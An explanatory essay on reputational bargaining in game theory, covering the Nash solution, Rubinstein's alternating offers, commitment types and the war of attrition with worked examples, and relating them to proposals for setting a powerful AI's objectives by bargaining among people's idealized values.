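# Reputational bargaining: when seeming stubborn wins a larger share, and what it means for bargaining over an AI's values

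## Bargaining over a surplus, and over what an AI should pursue

Reputational bargaining is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It covers negotiations in which one party cannot tell whether the other can give way. Its central finding is that a small doubt about this can greatly change the terms of agreement. The theory comes from economics, but it also bears on a proposal that a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) should take its objectives from a negotiation, real or simulated, among the values people would hold if they knew more and had thought longer.

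Suppose two parties can share a surplus, normalized to 1, if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise both get nothing. Any division that gives each of them something is better for both than no deal, so the wish to avoid failure doesn't determine which division they choose. The economist Schelling observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that wherever the parties settle, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that for years economists attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, thought that psychology outside their model would decide it.

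### The disagreement point and the Nash bargaining solution

A bargain should depend on what the parties would get if talks failed. This pair of payoffs is called the disagreement point. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) built a solution on it without describing any offers or counter-offers. He expressed each party's preferences as a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the party likes better, and set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point. He then set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other available agreement should be better for both parties. If the situation looks the same from either side, both should gain the same. And removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change their agreement.

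The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. This rule is called the Nash bargaining solution. To prove the result, Nash used the fact that utility has no natural unit, so both parties' utilities can be rescaled until the agreement with the largest product gives each a gain of 1. No available agreement then has gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a product above 1, which was the maximum. The available agreements therefore all fit inside a larger set that is symmetric between the parties and whose best points have gains that sum to 2. In that larger set, the first two conditions require choosing the point (1, 1). Since that point is also in the original set, the condition about shortened lists requires the same choice there.

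For a surplus of 1 that both parties value in proportion to their share, the rule gives each party its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains. With disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, party 1 gets d₁ + (1 − d₁ − d₂)/2. If both disagreement payoffs are zero, each party gets one half. If party 1 would get 0.2 without an agreement and party 2 would get nothing, the rule gives party 1 0.6 and party 2 0.4.

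The rule is less obvious in barter. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Each one's utility is measured on a separate scale, so these figures do not mean that Bill gained more than Jack.

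### Patience and alternating offers

Nash left out the haggling, which Ariel Rubinstein modeled in 1982 as a series of alternating offers. Party 1 proposes a division. Party 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later, and the exchange can go on without limit. Impatience pushes the parties to settle. Party i's discount rate rᵢ measures how fast an agreement loses value to it through delay, so a more patient party has a lower rate. A share x that arrives after time t is worth x·e^(−rᵢt) today.

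Rubinstein also required each party's plan to be in its own interest at every point where the party would have to act on it. Game theorists call this subgame perfection, and it rules out winning with a threat one would not carry out. Only one split meets this requirement. Binmore and colleagues give a proof due to Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let δᵢ be the fraction of a payoff's value that remains for party i after one period's delay.

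- If party 2 refuses an offer, the best it can hope for is the most it could ever secure as next period's proposer. It therefore accepts anything worth more than δ₂ times that amount, which sets a floor under party 1's share.
- Party 1 can also refuse, and wait one period for its own floor. This caps what party 2 can secure as proposer.

Together, the two bounds imply that party 1's share is at least (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). The same argument, with the best and worst cases swapped, shows that the share is also at most this amount. Party 1 asks for exactly this share, and party 2 accepts immediately.

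As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the advantage of making the first offer disappears and party i's share tends to rⱼ/(rᵢ + rⱼ), where rᵢ is its discount rate and rⱼ is the other party's. If party 1 discounts at 5 percent a year and party 2 at 10 percent, party 1 gets two thirds. With only one offer a year, it would get 0.683 as first proposer, so most of its gain over an even split comes from being more patient. If the discount rates are equal, each party gets half, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

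The prediction is precise, but small features of the bargaining procedure can change it. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, point out that even when offers are very frequent, the shares depend on the ratio of the pauses between offers. If two parties are equally patient but the pause after party 1 refuses is twice as long as the pause after party 2 refuses, party 1's share falls from one half to one third, even if both pauses last only seconds. Binmore and colleagues describe another case, in which the parties can split a dollar only into whole cents. If waiting one period reduces the dollar's value to each party by less than one percent, any division can be an equilibrium, though Binmore and colleagues think real bargainers seldom measure delay more finely than money.

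A party's option to leave for a deal elsewhere also differs from its disagreement point. If two equally patient parties alternate offers with very short gaps between them, and one has an outside option worth 0.3, that party still gets 0.5, because a threat to leave for 0.3 is not credible when staying brings 0.5. Only an option worth more than 0.5 would raise its share. But if the 0.3 is entered in Nash's formula as the party's disagreement payoff, with zero for the other side, the formula gives the party 0.65.

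### Being unable to give way

In Rubinstein's model, the party that loses least by waiting has the advantage. Schelling had earlier described a different source of advantage, being unable to retreat. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he first had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

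His main example is the sale of a house. The buyer values the house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as his limit achieves little if the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather not buy. A seller who can see the bet, and who prefers $16,000 to no sale, has to take the offer.

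Schelling found the same tactic in ordinary negotiations. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders would lose their positions if they returned with less than $2. A government negotiates while bound by a law that its legislature will not meet in time to change. An obstinate character can also bind a negotiator as a contract would, and a skilled negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. A man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

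The tactic can fail in several ways. The seller may not see the commitment, or may not believe it. The seller may also make a binding demand of $19,000 first. If the two bargain by letter and each sends a binding demand before receiving the other's, the demands are incompatible and there is no sale. A seller who can reach the third party may pay them a modest sum to cancel the bet.

Binmore and colleagues doubt how far bargainers can make such commitments, as Schelling did in his later work. A party may call its offer final, but the other can dismiss this as bluster unless carrying out the threat would be in the first party's interest. Even if both parties could commit freely, that would not determine the division. If party 1 committed to hold out for a share a, party 2 could do no better than commit to the remaining 1 − a, whatever the value of a.

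One response is to allow retreat but penalize it. In Dutta's (2023) *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, both parties announce demands, and a party that backs down incurs a penalty that rises with the amount it concedes. A greedy demand can then backfire, because the opponent would have to concede so much that it prefers to hold firm. If the parties never stay with a plan that both would want to renegotiate, then as the penalties become very large, they divide the surplus so that their gains stand in a fixed ratio, a rule known as the Kalai bargaining solution. The ratio depends on the parties' patience and on the relative size of their penalties. Both parties know all the penalties from the start, so neither can exploit the other's uncertainty.

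### Commitment types and reputation

In reputational models, a party needs no device for binding itself as long as the other side cannot rule out that it will never move. Abreu and Gul describe the immovable party by a single number, a. It always demands the share a, accepts any offer of at least a, and rejects anything lower. The literature calls such a party a commitment type, or an "obstinate", "behavioral" or "irrational" type. Every other party is flexible and concedes whenever that serves it. Conceding means accepting the other side's demand, which ends the bargaining. A party's reputation, z, is the probability that others assign to its being a commitment type.

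Reputation changes with behavior according to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a commitment type would certainly refuse an offer, while a flexible party would refuse it with probability h. A refusal then moves the party's reputation from z to

z / (z + (1 − z)h).

Suppose z starts at 0.05 and h is one half in every round. After one refusal, the reputation is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 0.095. It rises to about 0.17 after two refusals in a row and about 0.63 after five.

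How much a refusal raises a party's reputation depends on h. If flexible parties never refused, a single refusal would prove that the party was a commitment type, so flexible parties would gain by refusing too. If they always refused, a refusal would carry no information and the reputation would stay at 0.05. The theorist therefore has to work out together how often flexible parties imitate commitment types and how their opponents respond. When either side may be a commitment type, the result is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to concede, though delay hurts both.

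Abreu and Gul concede that a tiny chance of irrational stubbornness may seem a thin basis for a theory of who gets what, but they point out that Rubinstein's division also rests on something small, the slight impatience between one offer and the next. They add that even a small initial chance of stubbornness can become large as the parties watch each other, as it does in the example above. This is a good reason to take small doubts seriously, but we need evidence to know whether real bargainers hold such doubts, and about which demands.

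### Values in place of money

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what objective people should give to an AI far more capable than themselves. He did not want it to follow their literal instructions. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then Fred wants box B in the sense that matters. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred's own moral beliefs say that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If an AI worked out what Fred would want as the person he wishes to be, it would not include killing Steve among his wishes.

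Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everyone. The AI would estimate people's idealized values, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would then act where those values agree across humankind. Nobody negotiates in this scheme, but firmness would still matter, because Yudkowsky would give a wish more weight if people held it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak and confused preference of 60 percent. It would also take less consensus to keep the AI away from a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one.

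The scheme gives less guidance where idealized values conflict. The AI has less license to act when people strongly disagree, and if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. A later suggestion is to have delegates bargain on behalf of the conflicting values. It borrows from the moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is assigned delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate over what to do. If the delegates instead represent different people's idealized values, their negotiations could set an AI's objectives, an approach that may be called value bargaining.

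Value bargaining is a proposal, not a description of how developers train current systems. Yudkowsky presented even extrapolated volition as his view as of May 2004, and called some of its central measures ad hoc. He also thought choosing the objective was easier than designing an AI that would pursue an objective without wiping out humanity.

Suppose such a negotiation takes place anyway. The surplus is how much better a settlement is than no settlement, judged by the parties' values. One group might accept any of a wide range of futures, while another holds, even after full reflection, that a future in which its values get less than 80 percent is no better than failure. The second group's delegate resembles a commitment type with a = 0.8. A flexible party can imitate such a type in a wage dispute, but it may be unable to in value bargaining if the AI can examine people's motives as closely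 as it examines Fred's. People could still change what they really value before the AI looks, which raises the question of whether those who expect a negotiation over values would gain by becoming uncompromising now.

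## One party who may be stubborn against one known to be flexible

In the simplest reputational model, only party 1's type is in doubt. Party 1 may be a commitment type that insists on a share *a*, while both parties know that party 2 is flexible. David Kreps conjectured the outcome in 1990, and Roger Myerson proved it in his 1991 game theory textbook, using Rubinstein's alternating offers. According to *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a flexible party 1 cannot get much less than *a* when offers are frequent. This holds however small the chance that party 1 is a commitment type, as long as that chance is above zero and stays fixed while offers become more frequent. It also holds regardless of the parties' relative patience.

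Two equally patient parties would split the surplus evenly if each knew the other was flexible. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that party 1 is a commitment type that always demands 0.7, party 1 gets about 0.7 and party 2 about 0.3. The risk of meeting a real commitment type is too small to explain this by itself. If party 2 held out for half and lost everything in one negotiation out of 1,000, it would lose 0.0005 on average, but it gives up 0.2, or 400 times as much. Party 2 concedes this much because a flexible party 1 can act exactly as the commitment type would. Party 1 still gets about 0.7 even if it discounts at 10 percent a year and party 2 at only 5 percent, whereas Rubinstein's formula would give party 1 only a third without the 1 in 1,000 chance.

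### Origins in the chain-store game

The idea that a small doubt can have large effects comes from work on Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which a chain has shops in many towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one town after another. A price war in any town costs the chain more than sharing the market there. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it doesn't fight and the competitor enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The chain never fights, although most people would expect it to fight the first few entrants to deter the rest.

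In 1982 Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, added a small chance that the chain is a type that always fights. A flexible chain would then fight any early entrant so that later competitors still think it might be that type, and competitors therefore stay out until few towns remain.

Bargaining is harder to analyze because party 2 stays for more than one encounter and can refuse today to see whether party 1 gives way tomorrow. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, notes that reputation models seldom give sharp predictions when both sides are patient. Abreu and Gul explain why bargaining is an exception. Once both parties have shown that they are flexible, the negotiation can continue in only one way, so neither can influence the other's behavior by threatening a worse continuation.

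### Why party 2 must eventually give in

Suppose party 1 keeps demanding 0.7. Party 2 can accept and take 0.3, so it refuses only if it thinks party 1 is likely enough to yield. To see how likely, consider a wait so long that any agreement loses nine tenths of its value. If party 1 yields during the wait, party 2 gets at most the whole surplus. If party 1 does not yield, whatever party 2 gets later is worth at most 0.1 today. Let h be the chance that party 1 yields during the wait. Party 2 is willing to wait only if

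h + (1 − h) × 0.1 ≥ 0.3,

so h must be at least 2/9.

Only a flexible party yields, so if party 1 holds out through the wait, Bayes' rule raises its reputation from z to z/(1 − h), which is at least 9/7 times z. A reputation that starts at 0.001 would pass 1 after 28 such waits. A reputation is a probability and can't exceed 1, so party 2 must give in before then.

This shows that the negotiation ends, but the limit on its length is very loose. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, an agreement takes 46 years to lose nine tenths of its value, and 28 such waits take almost 1,300 years. Showing that party 2 gives in quickly requires a second argument.

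### Why it gives in almost at once

Let T be the latest time at which party 2 would give in to an opponent who never yields. In their proof, Fanning and Wolitzky consider how much party 2 can still get shortly before T. Suppose the parties are equally patient, and let L be the small fraction of its value that an agreement loses if delayed until T. Party 1 can get 0.7 at T by insisting on it, so it will not settle now for less than about 0.7 × (1 − L). Party 2 can therefore get at most 0.7L more than the 0.3 it could have by accepting.

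Now suppose party 2 considers holding out for nine tenths of the remaining time. If party 1 does not yield, the delay costs party 2 0.9L of its 0.3, or 0.27L. It can then hope for an improvement of at most 0.07L in the time left, so it is at least 0.2L worse off than if it had accepted at once. Holding out makes sense only if

h × 0.7L ≥ (1 − h) × 0.2L.

L cancels, and h must again be at least 2/9. As T approaches, party 2 loses less by waiting, but the most it can win shrinks in the same proportion, so it needs the same chance of success to keep refusing however little time is left.

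The same argument then applies to nine tenths of what remains, and so on. Each time party 1 fails to yield, its reputation grows by a factor of at least 9/7, so 28 repetitions would push it above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If T stayed above some fixed length as offers became more frequent, there would eventually be enough time before T for all 28 repetitions, each with a chance for party 2 to accept. So T must shrink to zero.

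Pei gives a shorter version, which also helps to show how frequent "frequent" has to be. Suppose party 2 makes an offer one period before T, and a period's delay again multiplies payoffs by δ. Party 1 can get a by waiting until T, so it accepts nothing below δa now. If party 1 accepts an offer with probability π, party 2 prefers making it to conceding only if

π(1 − δa) + (1 − π)δ(1 − a) ≥ 1 − a.

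This simplifies to π ≥ 1 − a for any period length. With a = 0.7, party 2 needs at least a 30 percent chance that party 1 accepts. A refusal then has a probability of at most 0.7, so it multiplies party 1's reputation by at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

If party 2 makes all the offers and the periods are short, working back from T gives about the same factor for each earlier refusal. If the probability that party 1 is stubborn starts at 0.001 and party 2 makes one offer a week, party 2 reaches an offer of 0.7 on its twentieth attempt, 19 weeks after the first. Party 1 knows this, so party 2 has to open with about 0.687, the present value of 0.7 in 19 weeks at a discount rate of 5 percent a year. A flexible party 1 gets this much even though it never makes an offer. If party 1 were known to be flexible, party 2 could use its control over the offers to keep almost the whole surplus.

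### The Coase conjecture

Economists already knew of a similar result in the theory of monopoly. In 1972 Ronald Coase considered the United States government as the only seller of federal land. After selling at a high monopoly price to the buyers willing to pay the most, the government would be tempted to cut the price for the rest, and then to cut it again. Buyers who foresee the cuts wait for them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12*, describes the seller as competing with its own "future selves". The Coase conjecture is that when the seller can change its price very often, the price starts near the competitive level.

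In an example that Joel Sobel and Ichiro Takahashi solved in 1983, a seller has one item that costs it nothing, and the item is worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. A seller who could commit to a single price would charge $50. A seller who cannot commit opens at $24 if a payoff loses 10 percent of its value between offers. The opening price drops to $9 if the loss is 1 percent, and to $1 if it is 0.01 percent.

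Myerson's result has the same structure. Suppose the buyer almost certainly values the item at $100, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of valuing it at only $30. If the seller can revise the price every few seconds, the item sells for about $30 almost immediately. A buyer who values it at $100 can refuse higher prices just as a $30 buyer would, and so keeps about $70 of the gain. Abreu and Gul credit Myerson with seeing that a commitment type can take the place of the low-value buyer. A type that demands 0.7 leaves party 2 with 0.3, just as the $30 buyer leaves the seller with $30.

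That remaining 0.3 also makes the result more reliable than some versions of the Coase conjecture. Wolitzky points out that when a buyer's value can be arbitrarily close to the seller's cost, as in the Sobel and Takahashi example, there are other equilibria in which the seller cuts prices only slowly, because any faster cut would lead buyers to expect the price to collapse. When even the least eager buyer would pay $30, the seller can always end the negotiation by charging $30. Reasoning back from that sale rules out the slow price cuts, apart from exceptional cases.

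### What the result depends on

Abreu and Gul consider a party 1 who could be any of several commitment types with different demands. As the chance that party 2 is a commitment type falls to zero while party 1's stays fixed, party 1's payoff approaches the largest of those demands. If one of the types demands 0.95, party 1 gets about 0.95, however rare that type is. This prediction is extreme partly because party 2 has no reputation of its own in the model. It is hard to believe of real negotiations, where each side usually has some doubt about the other.

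Party 2 must also know how the commitment type will behave, now and later. Suppose some commitment types insist on 0.7 for a month and then accept anything. Party 2 might reasonably wait out the month, since holding out so far does not show that party 1 will continue to do so. Wolitzky calls such types "non-transparent" and notes that the argument that T shrinks to zero fails for them. A type that bluffs about its minimum causes a different problem. In an example from Abreu and Gul, the type demands 0.7 but accepts anything above 0.56, and party 1 is patient enough to get 0.6 under Rubinstein's formula. Party 2 can then offer slightly more than 0.56. The commitment type accepts, while a flexible party 1 refuses, shows that it is flexible, and gets 0.6, so neither gets 0.7.

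*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) finds that the result weakens further when the buyer can leave for a deal elsewhere, with the Coase logic holding only in part.

The result also depends on whether the chance of commitment or the time between offers becomes small first. If the chance kept falling while offers stayed a week apart, as in the example, party 2 would need more and more offers to reach 0.7, and party 1's share would fall towards zero. But the number of offers grows only with the logarithm of the chance. When the chance is one in a million, it takes 39 offers instead of 20, and party 1 still gets about 0.675. The theorem is therefore a good approximation for negotiators who can exchange offers every week, even when the chance of commitment is very small.

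A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes equilibrium, so party 2 correctly anticipates how often a flexible party 1 will imitate the commitment type. Wolitzky later calculated how much a party can guarantee itself if it assumes only that its opponent responds optimally to some belief about how that party will behave. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of commitment, it can guarantee itself 13 percent of the surplus, provided it raises its demand over time to make up for the delay. This is a lot to gain from so small a doubt, but it is far below 70 percent. Much of the larger figure seems to depend on the parties having accurate expectations about each other, which people negotiating for the first time may not have.

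### Why revealing flexibility amounts to conceding

The result also explains what happens when a party that might have been stubborn shows that it isn't. Suppose each party may be a commitment type. Party 1 demands 0.7 and party 2 demands 0.6, so the demands are incompatible. After some time, party 2 proposes an even split. A type committed to 0.6 would never do this, so party 1 now knows that party 2 is flexible, while party 2 still doesn't know whether party 1 is.

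From that moment the parties are in Myerson's situation. If offers are frequent, party 1 can reject the even split, repeat its demand for 0.7 and expect party 2 to accept very soon. Party 1 might instead show that it is flexible too, but Abreu and Gul point out that it would do so only if this brought it at least 0.7. Either way, offering to meet halfway gets party 2 about 0.3, which it could have had at once by accepting party 1's demand.

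The same holds for party 1 if it is the first to soften. Both parties are free to propose any division at any time, but each in effect chooses only between repeating its original demand and accepting the other's. Abreu and Gul prove that this is true in the limit under any bargaining procedure that lets each party make at least one offer in every short interval, even if one makes far more offers than the other. The model therefore does not allow gradual compromise, and Wolitzky acknowledges that real negotiations do not work this way.

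## When both parties may be stubborn: the war of attrition

A party that shows it is flexible gets little more than what the other side's demand leaves over. When both parties may be stubborn, each therefore has a reason to repeat its demand and wait for the other to give in. Abreu and Gul reduce the negotiation to this waiting contest, which later papers call the concession game. Kreps and Wilson had analyzed a contest with much the same structure in 1982, in their work on the chain-store game.

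Party 1 demands a share a₁ and party 2 a share a₂, and the two demands add up to more than 1. At any moment either party can concede. If party 2 concedes, party 1 gets a₁ and party 2 gets 1 − a₁. If nobody ever concedes, both get nothing. Party 1 is a commitment type with probability z₁, and party 2 with probability z₂. Both parties know these probabilities, but neither knows the other's type. The demands stay fixed throughout. Abreu and Gul also let the parties choose their demands, but first had to work out what follows from each pair.

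### How fast each party concedes

Suppose both parties demand 0.6, and delay hurts both, as in a strike, so that each discounts at 5 percent a week. Party 2 can have 0.4 now by conceding. Waiting a week reduces the value of this by about 5 percent, or 0.02. If party 1 concedes during the week, party 2 gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. Party 2 is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding if the probability that party 1 concedes that week is 10 percent.

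The same comparison works for any demands. By waiting, party 2 loses interest at the rate r₂ on the 1 − a₁ that it could have now. If party 1 concedes, party 2 gains the difference between a₂ and 1 − a₁, which is a₁ + a₂ − 1. Let λ₁ be party 1's concession rate, the probability per unit of time that it concedes, given that it has not yet done so. Party 2 is indifferent between waiting and conceding when λ₁(a₁ + a₂ − 1) = r₂(1 − a₁), so

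λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Party 2's concession rate λ₂ follows from party 1's indifference in the same way, with the subscripts exchanged.

How often party 1 concedes depends on party 2's impatience, because only one rate leaves a flexible party 2 indifferent between conceding and waiting. Party 1 isn't trying to keep party 2 indifferent, but no other rate is consistent with gradual concession on both sides. If party 1 conceded more often, a flexible party 2 would stop conceding and wait, and a flexible party 1 would then have no reason to hold out. If party 1 conceded less often, a flexible party 2 would give in immediately, and party 1 would have no reason to concede.

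The rate λ₁ is an average over both types, because party 2 does not know which type it faces. Commitment types never concede, so a flexible party 1 has to concede faster than λ₁ to keep the average at λ₁. When party 1's reputation is one half, a flexible party 1 concedes at twice that rate, and when its reputation is 0.9, at ten times that rate.

### How reputation grows

Let F₁(t) be the probability that party 1 has conceded by time t. Since only a flexible party concedes, Bayes' rule puts party 1's reputation at time t, if it is still holding out, at

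z₁(t) = z₁/(1 − F₁(t)).

If party 1 does not concede at the very start, the probability that it is still holding out falls as e^(−λ₁t), and its reputation rises as z₁e^(λ₁t). With demands of 0.6 and a discount rate of 5 percent a week, each party's reputation therefore grows at 10 percent a week. It reaches 1 at

T₁ = −ln(z₁)/λ₁,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a reputation of 0.1, −ln(z₁) is about 2.3, and it rises by another 2.3 each time the reputation becomes ten times smaller. A reputation of 0.1 thus takes about 23 weeks to reach 1, and a reputation of 0.01 takes about 46 weeks. By then every flexible party has conceded, and only a commitment type can still be holding out.

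Fanning and Wolitzky compare this to a race. The party with the smaller T would be the first to convince the other that it will never move. Abreu and Gul use T to measure weakness, so the party with the larger T is weaker.

### Example A: unequal reputations

Suppose both parties demand 0.6 and discount the future at 5 percent a week, but party 1's reputation is 0.1 and party 2's is only 0.01. Party 1's reputation would reach 1 first, in week 23, when party 2's would have grown only to 0.1.

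This cannot be an equilibrium. In week 23 party 2 would become certain that party 1 is a commitment type, and a flexible party 2 would concede immediately. Party 2's reputation is 0.1 at that point, so there is a 90 percent chance that it is flexible and would concede. A flexible party 1 would therefore never concede in week 22, because waiting a few more days would give it a 90 percent chance of getting 0.6 instead of 0.4. Party 1 would stop conceding before week 23, which contradicts the assumption that it concedes at a steady rate until then.

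The same objection applies to a sudden burst of concession by party 2 at any other date except time 0, when party 1 has no earlier moment at which to hold back in anticipation. So the weaker party has to make its burst at time 0, and the burst must be just large enough for both reputations to reach 1 at the same time.

In Example A, party 2 concedes at once with probability 0.9. If it does not, its reputation jumps from 0.01 to 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, which equals party 1's. From then on, both reputations grow at the same rate and reach 1 in week 23. For any demands and discount rates, if party 2 has the larger T, the probability that it concedes at the start is

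F₂(0) = 1 − z₂e^(λ₂T₁).

Party 2 is willing to concede at the start, so its expected payoff from the game equals what it gets by conceding, 1 − a₁, or 0.40. Party 1 gets 0.6 if party 2 concedes at once, which happens with probability 0.9. Otherwise party 1 is indifferent between conceding and waiting, so it expects the 0.4 it would get by conceding. A flexible party 1 therefore expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58, from the game.

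Dividing both reputations by 100 would leave these payoffs unchanged. When the demands and the discount rates are equal, the formula for F₂(0) reduces to 1 − z₂/z₁, which depends only on the ratio of the reputations. With reputations of 0.001 and 0.0001, party 2 still concedes immediately with probability 0.9. The only difference is that if party 2 does not concede immediately, the contest can last up to 69 weeks instead of 23. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) uses this two-party case as the benchmark for studying one party that bargains with two others at once.

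Myerson's result is the limiting case in which party 2 is certainly flexible (z₂ = 0). Party 2 then concedes at once with probability 1, and party 1 gets its full demand. Party 1's strength depends on the size of its reputation relative to party 2's. A 1 in 1,000 chance that party 1 is stubborn gives it a large advantage if party 2 is certainly flexible, but none if party 2 is equally likely to be stubborn and the parties are otherwise alike.

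This makes the theory harder to apply. In Example A with the smaller reputations, the division depends on whether the parties think that 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 negotiators in party 2's position would never yield. People rarely have a basis for such fine distinctions. Fanning and Wolitzky similarly point out that real bargainers have only an imprecise idea of how likely an opponent is to have committed to a particular position.

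### Example B: a greedier demand

Suppose both parties have a reputation of 0.01 and are equally patient, but party 1 demands 0.8 while party 2 demands 0.6. The demands exceed the surplus by 0.4. Party 1's concession rate is r × 0.2/0.4, or half the discount rate, and party 2's is r × 0.4/0.4, or the full discount rate. With a discount rate of 5 percent a week, party 1's reputation would take 184 weeks to reach 1, and party 2's would take 92.

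The greedier party, party 1, is weaker because its demand leaves party 2 only 0.2 if party 2 concedes. Party 2 therefore loses little by refusing, and a small chance that party 1 will concede is enough to keep it waiting. As a result, a flexible party 1 rarely concedes, so holding out is weak evidence that party 1 is stubborn, and its reputation for stubbornness grows slowly.

To catch up, party 1 has to concede at once with probability 1 − 0.01 × e^(0.025 × 92), which is 0.9. It expects only 0.40, the share that party 2's demand leaves it. Party 2 expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.56. If party 1 had also demanded 0.6, it would not have had to concede at once, and both parties would have expected 0.40. Party 1's higher demand therefore mainly benefits party 2, whose expected share rises from 0.40 to 0.56.

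Party 1 would need a reputation of 0.1 to be on equal terms with party 2, whose reputation is 0.01. Differences in reputation matter less than differences in concession rates because T depends on the logarithm of reputation. Party 1's reputation grows half as fast, so it has to start at the square root of party 2's. That is ten times z₂ when z₂ is 0.01 but a hundred times z₂ when z₂ is 0.0001, so the size of the reputations matters as well as their ratio. If both were 0.0001, party 1 would concede at once with probability 0.99, compared with 0.9 when both are 0.01.

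Differences in impatience have a similar effect. Suppose both parties demand 0.6 and have reputations of 0.01, but party 1 discounts at 5 percent a week and party 2 at 10 percent. Party 2 loses twice as much by waiting, so party 1 has to concede at twice party 2's rate, and party 1's reputation reaches 1 in half the time. Party 2 therefore concedes at the start with probability 0.9. The payoffs are 0.58 and 0.40, as in Example A, so in this case being half as impatient helps party 1 as much as having ten times the reputation.

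In all these examples, the weaker party gets exactly what the other's demand leaves it, however far behind it is. Abreu and Gul note that a small change in either party's patience therefore affects only the stronger party. The same is true of reputation. If party 2's reputation in Example A were 0.05 instead of 0.01, party 1 would expect 0.50 instead of 0.58, but party 2 would still expect 0.40. A party gains from improving its own reputation only once it is the stronger party.

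### Why there is only one equilibrium

An ordinary war of attrition, in which both parties are known to be flexible, has many equilibria. The parties concede at the same rates λ₁ and λ₂ as before, but one of them may also concede at the start with any probability. In one equilibrium, party 1 always gives in immediately because it expects party 2 never to do so, and the reverse is also possible. The theory therefore predicts almost nothing about who gets the larger share.

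A small chance of commitment on both sides removes this freedom. The argument of Abreu and Gul rules out the alternatives one at a time:

- Both parties stop conceding at the same time. Once a flexible party knows that its opponent will never concede, it has nothing to wait for and gives in.
- The parties never both have a positive chance of conceding at the same instant. If party 1 might suddenly concede, party 2 would do better to wait a moment longer and see.
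- Neither party pauses and later resumes. If party 1 were sure not to concede for the next week, party 2 would rather concede now than during that week, so party 2 would pause as well. But then both would be waiting for nothing, and whichever party planned to concede at the end of the week would do better to concede earlier.
- Neither party concedes in a burst after the start. The other would stop conceding shortly before the burst, and such pauses cannot occur.

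So both parties concede at steady rates until a common end date, and one of them may also concede with positive probability at time 0. Because each party might concede at any time before the end date, it must be indifferent among those times, which fixes the rates at λ₁ and λ₂. Both reputations must also reach 1 at the same time, which determines which party, if either, concedes at time 0 and with what probability. An ordinary war of attrition lacks this last condition because, without commitment types, there is never a time by which every flexible party has conceded.

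Commitment types also remove a paradox in the war of attrition, a model the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1974. Two contestants fight over a prize, and each bears a cost for as long as the fight lasts. Wolitzky points out that if they value the prize differently and both concede gradually, the one who values it less wins more often. Suppose fighting costs each of them 1 a day, and the prize is worth 2 to party 1 and 1 to party 2. Each has to quit at a rate that keeps the other willing to fight, which is 1 a day for party 1 and 0.5 a day for party 2. Party 1 therefore loses two fights out of three.

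If each party has a 1 percent chance of being a type that never quits, these rates stay the same, but party 1's faster rate now builds its reputation twice as quickly as party 2's. Party 2 therefore has to quit at the start with probability 0.9, and party 1 wins about 93 percent of the fights. The party that wants the prize more now usually gets it, which seems much more plausible. This is some evidence that the equilibrium with commitment types is the sensible one, although the argument for it still assumes that both parties can calculate these rates and expect each other to follow them.

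### Example C: equal reputations, delay and deadlock

Suppose both parties demand 0.6, are equally patient and have the same reputation, say 0.01. Neither is ahead in the race, so neither concedes at the start. Each is willing to concede immediately for 0.4, so each expects 0.4. Together they expect 0.8, and the other 0.2 is lost.

Nearly all of this loss comes from delay. Permanent deadlock occurs only if both parties are commitment types, which has probability z₁z₂, or 1 in 10,000. Otherwise someone concedes by week 46. At a discount rate of 5 percent a week, the average dispute lasts about five weeks, and half end within three and a half. This delay reduces the value of the agreement by a fifth on average.

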